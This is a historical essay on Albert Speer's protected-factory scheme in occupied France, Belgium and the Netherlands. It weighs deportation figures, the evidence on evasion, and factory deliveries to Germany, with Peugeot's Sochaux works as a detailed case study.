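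Any count of deportations for October 1943 reflects the Resistance's actions as well as the first certificates. In July the journalist Yves Farge had founded a committee to fight the deportation of workers, which paid for help to evaders and centralised the production of false papers. On 19 August the committee got its informant Pierre Cosmi appointed head of Bichelonne's private office, a month before Bichelonne went to Berlin. On 28 September a Resistance group in Paris killed Julius Ritter, the SS colonel who ran the labour draft in France for Sauckel, without knowing who he was.

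### Arrivals in Bremen

The historian Helga Bories-Sawala approached the question from the German end. She drew a sample from the residents' registration cards of Bremen, a port with large shipyards and aircraft factories. It includes 851 male French civilian workers, whom she grouped by date of arrival. Her groups differ in length, so monthly averages are easier to compare:

| Arrival in Bremen | Men in the sample | Average per month |
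|---|---|---|
| 8 September 1942 to 19 February 1943 | 325 | 60 |
| 20 February to 23 April 1943 | 95 | 46 |
| 24 April to 20 September 1943 | 45 | 9 |
| 21 September 1943 to 3 February 1944 | 14 | 3 |
| 4 February to 9 June 1944 | 23 | 5.5 |

Arrivals fell by four-fifths before the agreement, which again counts against Speer's version, but they fell by another two-thirds after it. If the summer rate had continued, about 41 men in the sample would have arrived between late September and early February. Only 14 did, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Something reduced arrivals further after the Berlin meetings, at least in Bremen.

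Protected factories could explain the low deportation figures for autumn 1943, though de Taillac mentions a simpler reason. He writes that transfers to Germany stopped after the agreement until the end of the year. Speer and Bichelonne can take some credit for that pause, since it was part of the same change of policy. But it kept workers in France whether or not their employer had a certificate, so the low figures are weak evidence of what the certificates did.

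The sample has other limits. It covers only Bremen, and arrivals there could have dropped because German officials were sending Frenchmen elsewhere. The men are grouped by date, so a volunteer who arrived in November 1943 counts the same as a conscript. The dated groups also leave out 123 of the 851 men because they had not come directly from France. Above all, the cards record only people who reached Bremen, so they can't show whether a man who stayed in France hid on a farm, worked in a protected factory or was never summoned.

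One or two trains could account for most of the small rise in 1944, since 14 of the 23 men came from three departments in the south-west. But the men seem to belong to a different kind of draft from those who had arrived the previous summer. Their average age was 28, compared with 23 for the summer group, and about 70 per cent were outside the age groups liable for the STO, compared with 22 per cent.

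### The fourth Sauckel action

Sauckel went back to France for more workers in 1944. When he met Hitler on 4 January, he promised to try "with his fanatical determination" but would not guarantee a number, because success depended on how many German police he could have. Back to Normandy, a website with a timeline of the war, gives the resulting quota as four million workers from the occupied territories, including a million from France between 1 February and 31 December. The site gives little detail, and Speer remembered a total of 3.5 million. But the French figure works out to about 90,000 a month, which fits Speer's statement that the plan for the first half of the year was 500,000.

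Hitler had also just confirmed the factories' protected status. According to Speer's conference note in the Mazal Library, Hitler added that it was Speer's own affair whether Speer could do without French labour in Germany. Sauckel therefore had to find men at the same rate as in early 1943 while thousands of factories, including many of the largest, were officially closed to him.

To help Sauckel, Vichy widened the draft. A law of 1 February 1944 made men from 16 to 60 liable for compulsory labour. Two other laws of the same day targeted employers and labour office officials, whom Sauckel suspected of obstruction. He told the Central Planning Board on 1 March that after five or six hours of argument Laval had agreed to threaten officials with death if they sabotaged recruitment.

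That speech was Sauckel's fullest protest against the protected factories. He said the term simply meant that "the factory is protected against Sauckel". He didn't blame the French for taking advantage, since they could see that the Germans disagreed among themselves. But he spent as much time complaining about enforcement. He said German offices in France had been telling him for months that they had no means to carry out his orders. He wanted to make an example by hanging a prefect or a mayor if necessary, and warned that otherwise not one Frenchman would go to Germany. If local offices really had so few police, the draft would have struggled in 1944 even if no plants had been protected.

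Timm's question at the same meeting suggests that Sauckel's staff also hoped to search the protected factories for men they could spare. This threatened the arrangement, because workers had much less reason to take a protected job if any inspection could end their exemption. Milch put the question off and left the factories alone for the time being.

According to Spina, Léo Hamon of Farge's Resistance committee set fire to 200,000 census cards at the headquarters of the labour draft in Paris on the evening of 25 February. The cards covered men born in 1924, one of the next groups that Sauckel might have taken.

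In the first half of 1944, 33,000 workers went from France to Germany, under 7 per cent of the 500,000 planned. Speer cited the 33,000 figure in his defence, and the prosecution had earlier read it out from a report by Sauckel. The English transcript of the prosecution's speech assigns these workers to "the north". This is apparently a mistake for France without its northern departments, because the next line counts northern France with Belgium. The total for all of France was therefore somewhat higher, but Sauckel is unlikely to have left many workers out, since he had every reason to report as many as he could.

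On 23 June 1944, two and a half weeks after the Allied landings in Normandy, Laval suspended call-ups for work in Germany. His circular survives in an archive listed by EHRI, a Holocaust research portal.

### Whether Speer kept his promise

Whether Speer kept his word to Bichelonne, as he claimed, depends on what he had promised. French officials were spreading a broad version of the promise in the autumn, that nobody would have to go to Germany any more. This was never true. Speer had no power to abolish the draft, which resumed within months.

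Speer has a better case on the narrower promise to leave workers in protected factories alone. His official defended these factories to Sauckel in March, and by August more than 15,000 plants had protected status. If Sauckel had been able to raid them freely, they would have been the obvious place to look for skilled men, and he would probably have found more than 33,000 workers. But this evidence is indirect, because Speer gave the court no count of men taken from protected plants, and a few thousand could have been taken without much effect on the overall figures.

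Speer gave himself too much credit when he testified that any worker with a summons could find safety in a protected factory. S-2 factories did not protect men hired in 1944. But French officials had accepted the S-2 class in principle, so Speer had not exactly broken his word.

Speer's lawyer, Flächsner, read the court a passage from the French report that suggests how protection and evasion may have worked together. It described open hostility between Sauckel and Speer, and said that the growing superiority of one over the other in the last seven months of the occupation had made it much easier to resist deportation. The wording does not make clear which man had the upper hand, but Flächsner took it to be Speer, and the sentence makes little sense otherwise. A man who ignored a summons in 1944 knew that the Germans were divided and that a nearby factory might take him in. One office may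 have recorded him as an evader while another listed him as a protected worker.

The agreement came too late to end the mass departures, which had mostly stopped by the time Speer and Bichelonne met. It more plausibly helped prevent them from starting again. In 1944 Sauckel had a quota, a wider law and Laval's help, but still got only about 5,500 workers a month. Protection probably helped keep that number low, but so did the shortage of police and the habit of disobedience that had spread the previous summer.

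### Evidence that could separate the causes

Monthly departure totals alone can't show how much protection and evasion each reduced deportations. Departures equal the number of men called up multiplied by the share who left. Protection should mainly reduce call-ups, because officials could not call up men in protected plants, while evasion should reduce the share who left. If call-ups stayed high in early 1944 but few men reported, evasion was the main cause. If call-ups fell most where protected factories were common, and the share who left held steady, protection explains more of the decline.

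The records would also have to show where the missing men went. A man who responded to a summons by taking a job in a protected factory would look like an evader to the draft office, even though the certificate had kept him from being deported. The Savoie figures come close to what is needed because they count separately the men who left, those who were unfit and those who failed to turn up. A similar count for the spring of 1944 that also listed protected workers would be far more useful than another national total.

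Comparing regions would also help show whether protected status stopped deportations. Engineering plants were much more likely to have protected status around Dijon than around Nantes. If certificates kept people in France, departures of engineering workers in 1944 should have been lower around Dijon, after allowing for how the two areas differed before the agreement. Those earlier differences matter because, as Spina notes, more people left areas with more German troops in the winter of 1942–43.

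The S-2 factories offer the clearest test of whether protection prevented deportation, because a fitter hired in December 1943 was protected and one hired at the same plant in January was not. Both had the same employer and faced the same local police. If the January recruits were much more likely to be sent to Germany that spring, the certificate kept the earlier recruits at home. If hardly anyone from either group was sent, the draft was already too weak for the certificate to make much difference.

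## What protected factories delivered to Germany

Workers who stayed in France were useful to Speer only if they made goods that Germany received. Certificates may have kept workers at home without increasing deliveries. Testing this requires separate figures for the total output of French factories, the share that went to Germany, and the amount Germany received, which is the product of the first two.

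### A larger share of a smaller output

Suppose a foundry casts 1,000 tonnes a month and sends 600 to Germany. To qualify for protection, it raises the German share from 60 to 80 per cent, but a coal shortage cuts its output to 700 tonnes, so Germany gets 560. With the share raised from 60 to 80 per cent, deliveries fall whenever output drops by more than a quarter.

Something similar happened to French vehicles. The table uses Lessmann's figures for cars and trucks together:

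| Year | Vehicles built in France | Built for Germany | German share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 55,415 | 43,398 | 78% |
| 1942 | 43,006 | 38,957 | 91% |
| 1943 | 18,995 | 17,457 | 92% |
| 1944, to August | 8,109 | 7,459 | 92% |

Germany's share of French vehicles rose in 1942 and again slightly in 1943, but the number it received fell in both years. The 1942 fall was entirely in cars. Trucks mattered far more to the German army, which lost 50,000 of them at Stalingrad alone. French truck deliveries rose to 35,621 in 1942, then fell to 17,281 in 1943. Horn and Imlay (2014), in *The Politics of Industrial Collaboration during World War II*, likewise conclude that the Germans took a large share of the French car industry's output, but that this output had shrunk.

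French truck deliveries fell from the equivalent of 44 per cent of Germany's own truck production in 1942 to 19 per cent in 1943. German factories built about 12,400 more trucks in 1943 than in 1942, which made up for roughly two-thirds of the loss from France.

By 1942 more than nine in ten vehicles were already going to Germany, so a rule about shares could achieve little in the vehicle industry. According to *Working for the enemy*, a paper on French aircraft companies, Germany took everything those companies produced between July 1940 and August 1944. This came to 4,142 aircraft and 12,456 engines, about half of all French arms sales to the Reich. Protection could therefore help Germany in the aircraft industry only by keeping production up. The totals leave out repairs and maintenance, which were a large part of the companies' work.

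### Foundries, steel and consumer goods

For smaller firms, the only surviving evidence is often the percentage of their work done for Germany. A French record of 25 April 1944 lists two protected firms in Normandy. The Edmond Chevalier company in Verneuil-sur-Eure was working 75 per cent for Germany, and the Fonderie des Avenues, a foundry in Pont-Audemer, 85 per cent. The rest of the foundry's output was for the SNCF, the French national railway, which also carried German traffic. Both firms were above the 70 per cent threshold, though they may have been producing little.

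Steel output was falling before the scheme began. At Le Creusot, the large Schneider works in Burgundy, average monthly production fell 16 per cent, from 11,376 tonnes in 1941 to 9,590 in 1942. Françoise Berger has calculated that total French steel output fell significantly in 1943, and coal output also fell after peaking in 1942. The steel committee, CORSID, was keen to produce for Germany, but its members could not roll steel without coal. The fall in steel output also left less steel for the engineering firms that made up about half of the protected factories.

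Germany's share of consumer goods is harder to judge. At Nuremberg, Speer's lawyer cited an estimate that over 40 per cent of this output stayed in France. If that was right, Germany received less than 60 per cent, well under the threshold in Speer's letter. The French ministry tended to list firms that mattered mainly to France, which would explain the shortfall.

Speer wanted French factories to make civilian goods such as shoes and blankets so that German plants could produce more arms. The common post-war defence that a firm had made only civilian goods is therefore weaker than it seems. Even good delivery figures would measure only part of what Speer wanted from these factories. Measuring the rest would require a count of the German plants that actually switched to armaments because French ones had taken over their work.

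### Volkswagen's programmes at Peugeot

The carmaker Peugeot's experience shows in much more detail what could happen between an order and a delivery. Its main works, at Sochaux near Montbéliard in eastern France, employed about 8,000 people during the Occupation, roughly half as many as in 1939. The Germans had classed it as a priority plant by 1942, but the draft still took about 1,200 of its workers by 1944.

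In February 1943 Volkswagen's managers, led by the designer Ferdinand Porsche, asked the German procurement office in Paris for control of Peugeot, particularly its foundry. The labour authorities were about to remove another 400 men from Peugeot, and Porsche had telegraphed Sauckel to object. General Max Thoenissen, who ran the procurement office, warned that if the men stayed, other armaments plants would have to give up 400 instead.

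Peugeot's workers went on strike for a day, and early in March Porsche had the withdrawal stopped. On 27 March the two companies agreed that Volkswagen would be responsible for carrying out the production programme at Sochaux, while Peugeot kept its property and commercial management. Volkswagen also promised to press for the works to be declared a protected plant as soon as possible. The case is not a direct test of Speer's later agreement with Bichelonne, but Volkswagen was offering much the same exchange.

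Lessmann traces what became of the orders:

| Order | Date of order | Delivered by July 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 cylinder heads for Volkswagen's military car | Autumn 1941 | 1,000 |
| Engine blocks and other engine parts for the same car | May 1943 | None |
| Parts for a half-track built by Demag | Accepted February 1943 | 2 per cent |
| Engine cowlings for the Ta 154 fighter aircraft | July 1943 | 0.5 per cent |

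These numbers come largely from an account that Peugeot drew up in October 1944, which ended up in the file of a French investigation into the company. By then, low figures made Peugeot look better. German records support the general picture, though. In April 1944 only three-quarters of the tools for the aircraft cowlings were in place.

Peugeot could deliver when it knew the product. It built 27,415 vehicles during the Occupation and supplied about 1,100 pairs of tracks for a different half-track. Its managers had welcomed the track work in 1941 because it needed few tools and no specialists. Peugeot also made 12,000 brake units for the engineering company Klöckner-Humboldt-Deutz. The orders that failed needed new tools before production could start, and Peugeot's worst labour shortage was of toolmakers.

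### Bombs, shortages and German muddle

On the night of 15 July 1943, 150 British bombers attacked Sochaux. Most of the bombs hit the houses behind the works and killed 125 people, but the raid also destroyed the machine shop and most of the foundry that had attracted Volkswagen. Renault had suffered worse at Billancourt, where a raid in March 1942 wrecked 15 per cent of its machines and killed 400 people, and another in April 1943 did far more damage. Bombing is an obvious part of the explanation for the truck industry as a whole, but it can't account for the cylinder heads, because Peugeot had held that order for more than a year and a half before the Sochaux raid.

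Labour losses explain less than managers suggested. Peugeot's workforce in the region fell by only 5 per cent between 1942 and 1943, from 8,450 to 8,033. The loss of skilled workers did more harm. In September 1943 the company complained that the Sauckel actions had taken most of its toolmakers. Other men had gone into hiding on farms, some with Peugeot's help. Volkswagen had stopped one withdrawal of workers in March, but German officials were still discussing that summer whether Peugeot's workers needed protection from the labour draft.

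The Germans caused much of the delay themselves. The aircraft maker Junkers also wanted Peugeot, and in the weeks before the March agreement Junkers and Volkswagen tried to outbid each other, apparently by each promising 6,000 extra workers. The first workers that Volkswagen's representatives at Sochaux helped to obtain, in May, were 190 Moroccan prisoners of war. In August the local armaments command reported that five months had passed partly without result. Nobody had settled what Peugeot was to make, and Volkswagen had no proper planning staff for the aircraft work.

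On 17 September, while Bichelonne was negotiating in Berlin, Volkswagen's managers met Peugeot's in Paris. Jean-Pierre Peugeot and his directors complained that Volkswagen kept changing the programme. Anton Piëch of Volkswagen replied that Peugeot was trying to get out of the aircraft order, and threatened to have the factory closed. Volkswagen also wanted Peugeot to make parts for the V-1 flying bomb, which it called device 1114 and which Piëch described as an accessory for motor vehicles.

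When a Peugeot director objected that the new work would halt production for months, Porsche said this was unimportant and told him to stop everything else. That included the engine parts for Volkswagen's own car, so Volkswagen was partly responsible for Peugeot delivering none of them. The V-1 work never started. The aircraft whose cowlings now had priority was built mostly of wood, and the glue ate into the joints. Germany cancelled it in June 1944, so the cowlings would have been useless even if Peugeot had delivered them all on time.

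Shortages of coal, electricity and transport limited every firm, whoever supervised it, and probably explain more of the general decline than anything particular to Peugeot. At Sochaux these shortages became decisive only late in the occupation. Deliveries from suppliers became less and less reliable from the spring of 1944, and production practically stopped from June, when the railways were under constant attack and the power was failing.

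### Deliberate slowness

Peugeot's managers also worked slowly on purpose. They sent blueprints back and forth between Paris and Sochaux, reported them lost, or altered small details to force a new round of letters. They moved casting moulds to Bordeaux and back for invented reasons. Workers hid materials and used bad tools, so that parts needed reworking.

After the raid of July 1943, the company delayed rebuilding and let a sabotage group choose which machines to blow up. The group worked with Harry Rée, an agent of the Special Operations Executive, which organised British sabotage in occupied Europe. An explosion on 5 November destroyed compressors in the forge, and there were thirteen more attacks by mid-March 1944. Some put central equipment out of action for weeks or months.

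The historian M. R. D. Foot wrote that Rée had threatened Peugeot with another air raid if it refused to cooperate. Rée's own account was more guarded, and Lessmann leaves the question open. A firm that feared bombing had a business reason to help a saboteur, because losing a few compressors would cost less than a second raid. But helping him also carried personal risks. In March 1944 the German security police arrested several directors and deported them to concentration camps, where two, Henry and Margaine, were killed.

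Much of the evidence for the paperwork tricks comes from Peugeot and its employees after the Liberation, when they had reason to describe ordinary delay as resistance. The German documents are more useful because they were written at the time. In January 1943 Thoenissen's chief of staff discussed the impression that French factories were making difficulties over new orders, and mentioned months of negotiation with Peugeot over the half-track parts. At a meeting with Field Marshal Milch in February, someone said that the French were playing the different programmes at Peugeot off against each other.

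But German officials had their own reasons to blame the French. In the same letter of January 1943, the procurement office admitted that until late autumn 1942 Germany had overloaded French industry with orders, hardly checking whether the factories could fill them. Jean-Pierre Peugeot told Volkswagen that before the war his company had needed three years to bring a new model into production. This may have been an excuse, but it was also a reasonable account of how long it took to develop a car. A manager who wanted to delay work could do so largely by leaving such problems unsolved.

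After the war, Ford's French company claimed that it had deliberately built fewer vehicles than it could have. Whether it did so is a central question of Horn and Imlay's study. The company's deliveries to the German army don't settle the matter, since a firm can deliver every month and still produce less than it could. François Marcot has argued more generally that French employers deliberately under-produced.

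To prove that an owner deliberately held back production, historians would need to know how much his factory could have made. Suppose a plant has enough workers for 80 per cent of its normal output but enough coal for only 60 per cent. If it produces 55 per cent, the owner held back at most five points, though he may claim after the war to have held back 45. A late delivery of steel, or the fatigue of men working a 54-hour week, could just as easily explain those five points. Historians would need records of the plant's monthly supplies as well as its output, and few firms can have kept such good records through bombing and evacuation.

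Comparing different jobs in the same factory avoids part of this difficulty. Peugeot's truck line kept running until May 1944, but the factory took until that same month to tool up for cylinder heads, a much older order than the others that failed. Both jobs shared the same power supply and managers, so the delay looks like a choice, and Peugeot had told Volkswagen that it would rather build its own trucks. But the trucks also went to the German army. Peugeot seems to have been slow with new war work that would tie it more closely to Germany and attract more bombers, and fairly dependable with work that kept its own lines in use.

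A firm could also hold back without sabotage. Homburg (2005), in *Aspects économiques de l'occupation allemande en France, 1940-1944*, studied the electrical engineering industry, where the big French and German companies had old ties with each other and with American companies. Those ties made it easier for German companies to use French plants. By 1943, however, managers on both sides limited their collaboration because they could see that the balance of power was about to shift and that they would need the Americans after the war. At Peugeot, in August 1943, German officials read a request to build 1,000 extra trucks as a sign that the company was preparing for peace.

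### Judging the scheme by its results

Drawing on the economic historians Milward and Harald Winkel, Lessmann writes that, on average, half of all French industrial production served German purposes during the Occupation. Without French metalworking and raw materials, Germany could not have reached its high armaments output of the last war years. More recent estimates put Germany's share of French production at between a third and a half.

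Buchheim (1986) reports a wartime German calculation that the occupied territories had contributed goods and services worth 85 to 90 billion Reichsmarks by the first quarter of 1944. The largest part came from western Europe. These totals cover several years, mostly before protected factories existed, so they do not show what protection added.

France's payments to Germany are an even poorer guide to what the factories delivered, because France owed occupation costs whether or not a particular factory finished its order. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* calculates that these payments cost the French the equivalent of a 16 per cent cut in consumption for twenty years.

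Annual production figures come closer to showing what the protected factories delivered, but they cannot isolate the effect because the scheme operated for less than three months of 1943. French factories would have reached roughly that year's total of 17,281 trucks by building 1,600 a month for Germany until the end of September and 960 a month afterwards, or by building 1,200 a month and then 2,160. Monthly deliveries would have fallen by 40% under the scheme in the first case and risen by 80% in the second.

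Some factories may also have been protected before October 1943. Lessmann dates the first *Sperrbetriebe* to June 1943 and describes Speer and Bichelonne as extending an existing system of protected plants. If important factories were already protected by the summer, comparing the months before and after October would miss part of the effect of protection.

The figures for 1944 are also hard to interpret. Germany received 7,431 French trucks that year. Averaged over the eight months to the end of August, that is about 930 a month, a third below the 1943 average. But if nearly all of them left the factories before the Allied landings in June, the rate was about 1,490 a month, slightly above the 1943 average. In that case, truck deliveries had stopped falling by the first winter and spring of the scheme.

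That would be the best result anyone could reasonably claim for protection in this industry, and it would still be only half the 1942 rate. It would be significant, though, because another levy of toolmakers on the scale of early 1943 might have reduced output further. Comparing each plant's monthly figures with the date of its certificate could show whether the timing fits. Without those figures, there is no good evidence that protected factories raised deliveries to Germany, but there is a reasonable case that they slowed the decline.

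## Protected factories in Belgium and the Netherlands

Speer made the agreement for France with Bichelonne, whose government had passed the draft laws and whose officials would list the factories to be protected. He had no such partner in Belgium or the Netherlands, whose governments had fled to London, but he extended the scheme to both countries anyway. If it worked there too, it did not require a collaborating government, only an occupier who could threaten workers with the draft and exempt them from it. The evidence is much thinner than for France, and Speer is the only source for some basic facts.

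### Two kinds of occupation

Belgium surrendered at the end of May 1940 and came under a German military administration. General Alexander von Falkenhausen was military governor, and Eggert Reeder ran the administration. The Belgian ministries stayed open under their most senior civil servants, the secretaries-general. Gillingham notes in *The Baron de Launoit* that Reeder never had more than a thousand officials, so he depended on Belgians to carry out his directives.

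The Netherlands surrendered after five days of fighting. A German civil commissioner, Arthur Seyss-Inquart, governed the country and controlled its labour offices. In May 1941 the Germans put those offices under a new central bureau.

### The draft in Belgium

In June 1940, according to *Zwangsarbeit unter dem Hakenkreuz*, the Germans agreed with the Belgian authorities that nobody would have to go to Germany to work or lose benefits for refusing, and that Belgians who did go would not have to work in arms or munitions factories. Germany had deported tens of thousands of Belgian workers in the First World War, and the international outcry had made the new occupiers cautious. But by 1942 they were cutting benefits to pressure the unemployed. Selleslagh finds in *De tewerkstelling* that about 80 per cent of the Belgians who went to Germany ended up in the arms industry.

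On 6 March 1942 the military administration decreed compulsory labour within Belgium. It had wanted the secretaries-general to issue the decree, but they refused, and the one responsible for labour resigned in protest. A second German decree, on 6 October, made men aged 18 to 50 and unmarried women aged 21 to 35 liable for work in Germany. These were the same ages as in the French law of the previous month. Belgium had no collaborating government to issue the decrees, so the Germans issued them, and the draft went ahead.

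A lack of Belgian cooperation made the draft harder to carry out. German officials had to copy names from the registers in town halls, where Belgian staff gave no help and sometimes hid or falsified the books. German commissions also went through firms' staff lists, though many managers refused to show them or produced old ones. The commissions visited only firms that were not important to the war effort, so a year before Speer's scheme, men in plants with German orders already had less to fear from them than men in other plants.

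In 1943 the Germans switched to calling up whole age groups, starting with men born in 1920 and 1921. Those born from 1922 to 1924 followed in March 1944, several months after protected factories were introduced.

Selleslagh counts 224,300 volunteers up to the end of October 1942 and 189,542 conscripts from then until July 1944. That is an average of about 9,000 conscripts a month, but the total does not show how many left before and after the autumn of 1943. Spoerer's estimate in *Zwangsarbeit unter dem Hakenkreuz* is slightly lower, at no more than 350,000 to 400,000 people in all, about half of them volunteers. German propaganda celebrated the departure of the 300,000th volunteer, but that figure was a count of journeys, so a man who came home on leave and went back was counted twice.

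Belgians won one exemption by negotiation. In March 1943 the Germans stopped drafting women for work in Germany after talks with Olbrechts, the secretary-general then responsible for labour. Catholic social organisations had pressed for the talks, as had Maria Baers above all, who represented the Christian women's movement. The exemption applied regardless of where a woman worked or what she made.

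### What Belgian employers asked for

Belgian employers had tried to link production to protection long before Speer did. The Galopin committee, an informal group of leading bankers and industrialists, had favoured limited production for Germany since 1940, and business spokesmen presented this production as the surest way to prevent deportations. But Gillingham found that when Belgian negotiators asked for guarantees for their workers in return for particular goods, the Germans always replied that they had no authority to give any, for example at a meeting on 11 February 1943 about making a certain grade of steel.

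The record of that meeting survives in the papers of Baron de Launoit, who controlled Ougrée-Marihaye, the largest steel producer in Belgium. In the summer of 1940 de Launoit hoped for far-reaching cooperation with a victorious Germany and concluded one agreement to bring it about, but little came of it. According to Gillingham, his group's account of its wartime policy is one of the documents in which businessmen called the protection of labour their first priority. The labour draft began only in 1942, so it can't explain why de Launoit sought German partners in 1940, but he may have worried about losing steelworkers by 1943, when the men were leaving.

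The industrialist Léon Bekaert described another approach in a letter to Baers on 5 November 1942, which Selleslagh prints. Bekaert wrote that employers' leaders had protested against the draft, but that the senior German authorities in Belgium also disliked it. These authorities had promised to apply it as gently as possible and asked for protests to stay private. Bekaert preferred quiet instructions to every employer to do all he could to reduce the number of workers selected. He admitted that this would make it look as though employers had done nothing. The policy also suited a businessman who had to go on dealing with the Germans, though the managers who withheld their staff lists were taking a real risk.

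### Protection reaches Belgium

Spoerer dates protected factories in Belgium to the autumn of 1943, when Speer barred labour recruiters from plants important for armaments. Germany would place orders with Belgian firms instead of bringing Belgian workers to Germany. In testimony published by Harvard Law School, Speer said that Belgium and the Netherlands had "soon followed" France and that workers there had the same protection.

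His letter of October 1943 covered the whole of the occupied west, so in principle a Belgian plant would have had to send 70 per cent of its output to Germany to qualify. That was a fairly high bar, since Selleslagh puts Germany's share of Belgian metal production at 60 per cent, although many individual plants must have been above the average. Speer told the court that the entire production of Belgium and the Netherlands was protected, but Spoerer's narrower description is more believable, because Speer had said the same of France, where it was not true.

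Neither Speer nor Spoerer gives the number of protected plants or workers in Belgium, or says which office issued the certificates. In northern France the Military Commander issued them, and the Brussels command probably did the same. Belgium had no equivalent of the French ministry's lists, which had added thousands of small firms that mattered mainly to France. Without a ministry to argue for such firms, the Belgian scheme may well have covered a smaller share of industry, but only a count could confirm this.

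Gillingham doubts that production protected Belgian workers at all. If it had, he argues, deportations should have fallen as production rose. Instead, both rose until the end of 1943 and then fell. Belgium produced goods for Germany worth about 1.07 billion Reichsmarks in 1941, 1.25 billion in 1942 and 1.26 billion in 1943. These figures correct an obvious misprint in his units.

This is a good argument against what businessmen said before the autumn of 1943, when nobody on the German side could promise them anything, but a weaker one against Speer's scheme. Germany wanted more goods and more workers, so both totals could rise even if each order kept some men at home. Production also grew by less than 1 per cent in 1943, the first full year of a mass draft, so the two hardly rose in parallel.

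The timing could even count in Speer's favour. French departures had collapsed before he met Bichelonne, but if Gillingham is right, Belgian departures were still rising then and fell only after protection arrived, as we would expect if it worked. Gillingham attributes the fall in departures to a general collapse of German authority. Production also dropped in 1944, but this does not clearly support his explanation, because he puts the drop down to shortages of coal and transport, which would have reduced output even in factories that kept their workers.

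Gillingham's conclusions were controversial in Belgium. A progressive publisher brought out his book in Dutch in 1979 as *Geld maken in oorlogstijd* ("Making money in wartime") (Luyten 2019).

### How Belgians stayed out of Germany

Selleslagh estimates that at least 200,000 Belgians refused the draft, slightly more than the Germans managed to send to Germany. In May 1944, the Germans called up 2,510 people in the province of Limburg. Of these, 1,263 reported to the recruiting offices and one left for Germany. Selleslagh does not explain what happened to the other 1,262 who reported. Some were presumably unfit or slipped away afterwards. Some may also have had jobs that exempted them, since Limburg's large coal mines were working at full capacity.

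Many of those who refused the draft still worked for Germany. Belgian building firms secretly hired them, without any promise from Speer, to work on the Atlantic Wall in France. The work was hard, but the men preferred it to compulsory labour in Germany. The Resistance also forged papers showing that a man had a steady job and was therefore exempt, so such jobs must have given some protection. Other young men enrolled at universities, until the Germans tried to make a year's work a condition of entry.

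Hiding was expensive, and the Belgian government in exile tried to help pay for it. In November 1942, Belgian and British services parachuted in a trade unionist with a million francs to take 100 skilled workers out of production by hiding them for about four months. The plan worked for two months, but then some of his agents ran out of money and turned to armed robbery.

A larger fund, Socrates, followed in 1943. The young banker Raymond Scheyven raised loans for it inside Belgium, partly from industrialists, and London promised to repay them. The fund paid a man in hiding 500 to 600 francs a month, plus something for each dependant. That was about a third of an average family's income, judging by Selleslagh's figures for police pay. Socrates spent 98.6 million francs on these men, enough for at most 197,000 monthly payments, or roughly one for each of the 200,000. Most must have lived on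 help from family and friends or on illegal work, so a legal, paid job would still have been attractive. The industrialists who lent to Socrates may also have been producing for Germany, in which case they were helping to support men who hid instead of working in factories like theirs.

### The Dutch draft

The Germans tightened the Dutch labour draft in small steps. From March 1941 labour offices could assign unemployed people to work within the Netherlands, and a year later they could send them abroad. From April 1942 firms had to give up a percentage of their staff, and the first train of conscripts left in mid-June. Early in 1943 the Germans began closing whole businesses and telling the employees to go to Germany.

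A German report printed in *Nederlandse historische bronnen 1* found that by the end of 1942 far more of the Dutch population was ready to turn from passive to active resistance. In the spring of 1943 the Germans ordered 300,000 former Dutch soldiers, whom they had released in 1940, to report for work in Germany. The order set off the strikes of April and May (Duitsland Instituut, 2023). Spoerer writes that the Germans put the strikes down brutally but got only 11,000 of the soldiers, under 4 per cent.

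On 8 May the Germans announced a labour draft for all men aged 18 to 35. According to Anne Frank House's *Mandatory registration for forced labour*, they expected 170,000 men to register, but 54,000 did. Many of the rest hid, while others obtained certificates that they were unfit or that their family or employer could not spare them.

EHRI's *Lijst van bij het rijksbureau in dienst zijnde personen* describes a similar plea from an employer in the same week. One of the Dutch state offices for industry sent the German armaments inspectorate a list, dated 11 May 1943, of staff who qualified for exemption from the recall of former soldiers. So the inspectorate was already handling exemptions five months before Speer's letter, but for named individuals rather than whole plants.

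### Speer's man in The Hague

The businessman Richard Fiebig became Speer's representative in the Netherlands in 1942. NIOD's *Richard Fiebig en de uitbuiting van de Nederlandse industrie 1940-1945*, which introduces a study by the historian Joggli Meihuizen, calls him the most powerful person in Dutch industrial production. It credits him with persuading much of Dutch business to work for the German war effort without complaint. His office is the most likely to have granted protected status in the Netherlands.

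That is a guess, because even less is known about the Dutch scheme than the Belgian one. Spoerer credits protected factories with easing the pressure in France and Belgium but doesn't mention them in his account of the Netherlands. The remaining evidence, Speer's testimony and the scope of his letter, doesn't establish how many Dutch plants had certificates or whether any particular firm sought one. Dutch firms' cooperation with Fiebig doesn't show that they wanted protection, since much of it presumably came before protection was available.

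Other German offices had different priorities. Van Buren's *Kolenwinning onder Duitse druk* shows that Paul Pleiger, who was responsible for German coal, accepted damage to industry in the occupied countries because it freed workers and materials that Germany could use. In early 1942 Pleiger also gained authority over coal in those countries. A Dutch plant that Speer wanted to keep running might therefore have needed coal from an organisation that had been willing to let it close.

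An earlier exemption for war work had failed to protect Jewish workers. In September 1942 Seyss-Inquart declared, in terms binding on the SS, that skilled Jewish workers could stay in firms working for the German army or on transferred orders. By the following spring the armaments inspectorate was protesting about their removal, which for most meant deportation to a death camp. Protected factories dealt with a labour draft rather than genocide, but the episode shows that the police could override an economic exemption.

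### Speer's claim of one in ten

Speer testified that, outside France too, only about a tenth of the workers demanded in early 1944 were taken to Germany. He attributed this to keeping to his policy. Checking the figure would require each country's quota and the number of people who left between January and June, but the Belgian and Dutch totals are not broken down that way.

The claim is plausible for Belgium, given what happened in Limburg. The figure may even be too high, since the French figures that Speer gave in the same answer come to less than 7 per cent. For the Netherlands, there is no evidence from those months to check the claim against.

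Even if Speer's number was right, it would not show that protection was responsible, because refusal alone could reduce a draft to a tenth of its target. Before the scheme existed, the recall of Dutch soldiers had brought in fewer than one in ten of the men sought. *Zwangsarbeit unter dem Hakenkreuz* reports that in Norway, which Speer did not list among the countries with protected factories, the Germans wanted 35,000 men for construction work in the north in 1943 and got 3,000.

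### The three countries side by side

| | France | Belgium | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the promise | Speer, to a French minister | Speer, with no known Belgian partner | Speer, with no known Dutch partner |
| Whether it held | Largely, as far as the evidence goes | Unknown | Unknown to September 1944, doubtful afterwards |
| Evasion | Nearly 250,000 evaders | At least 200,000 | About two-thirds of the men expected in May 1943 did not register |
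| Earlier agreement among employers to produce for Germany | Branch committees, set up by the state | Galopin committee, from 1940 | Wide cooperation, but no documented agreement |

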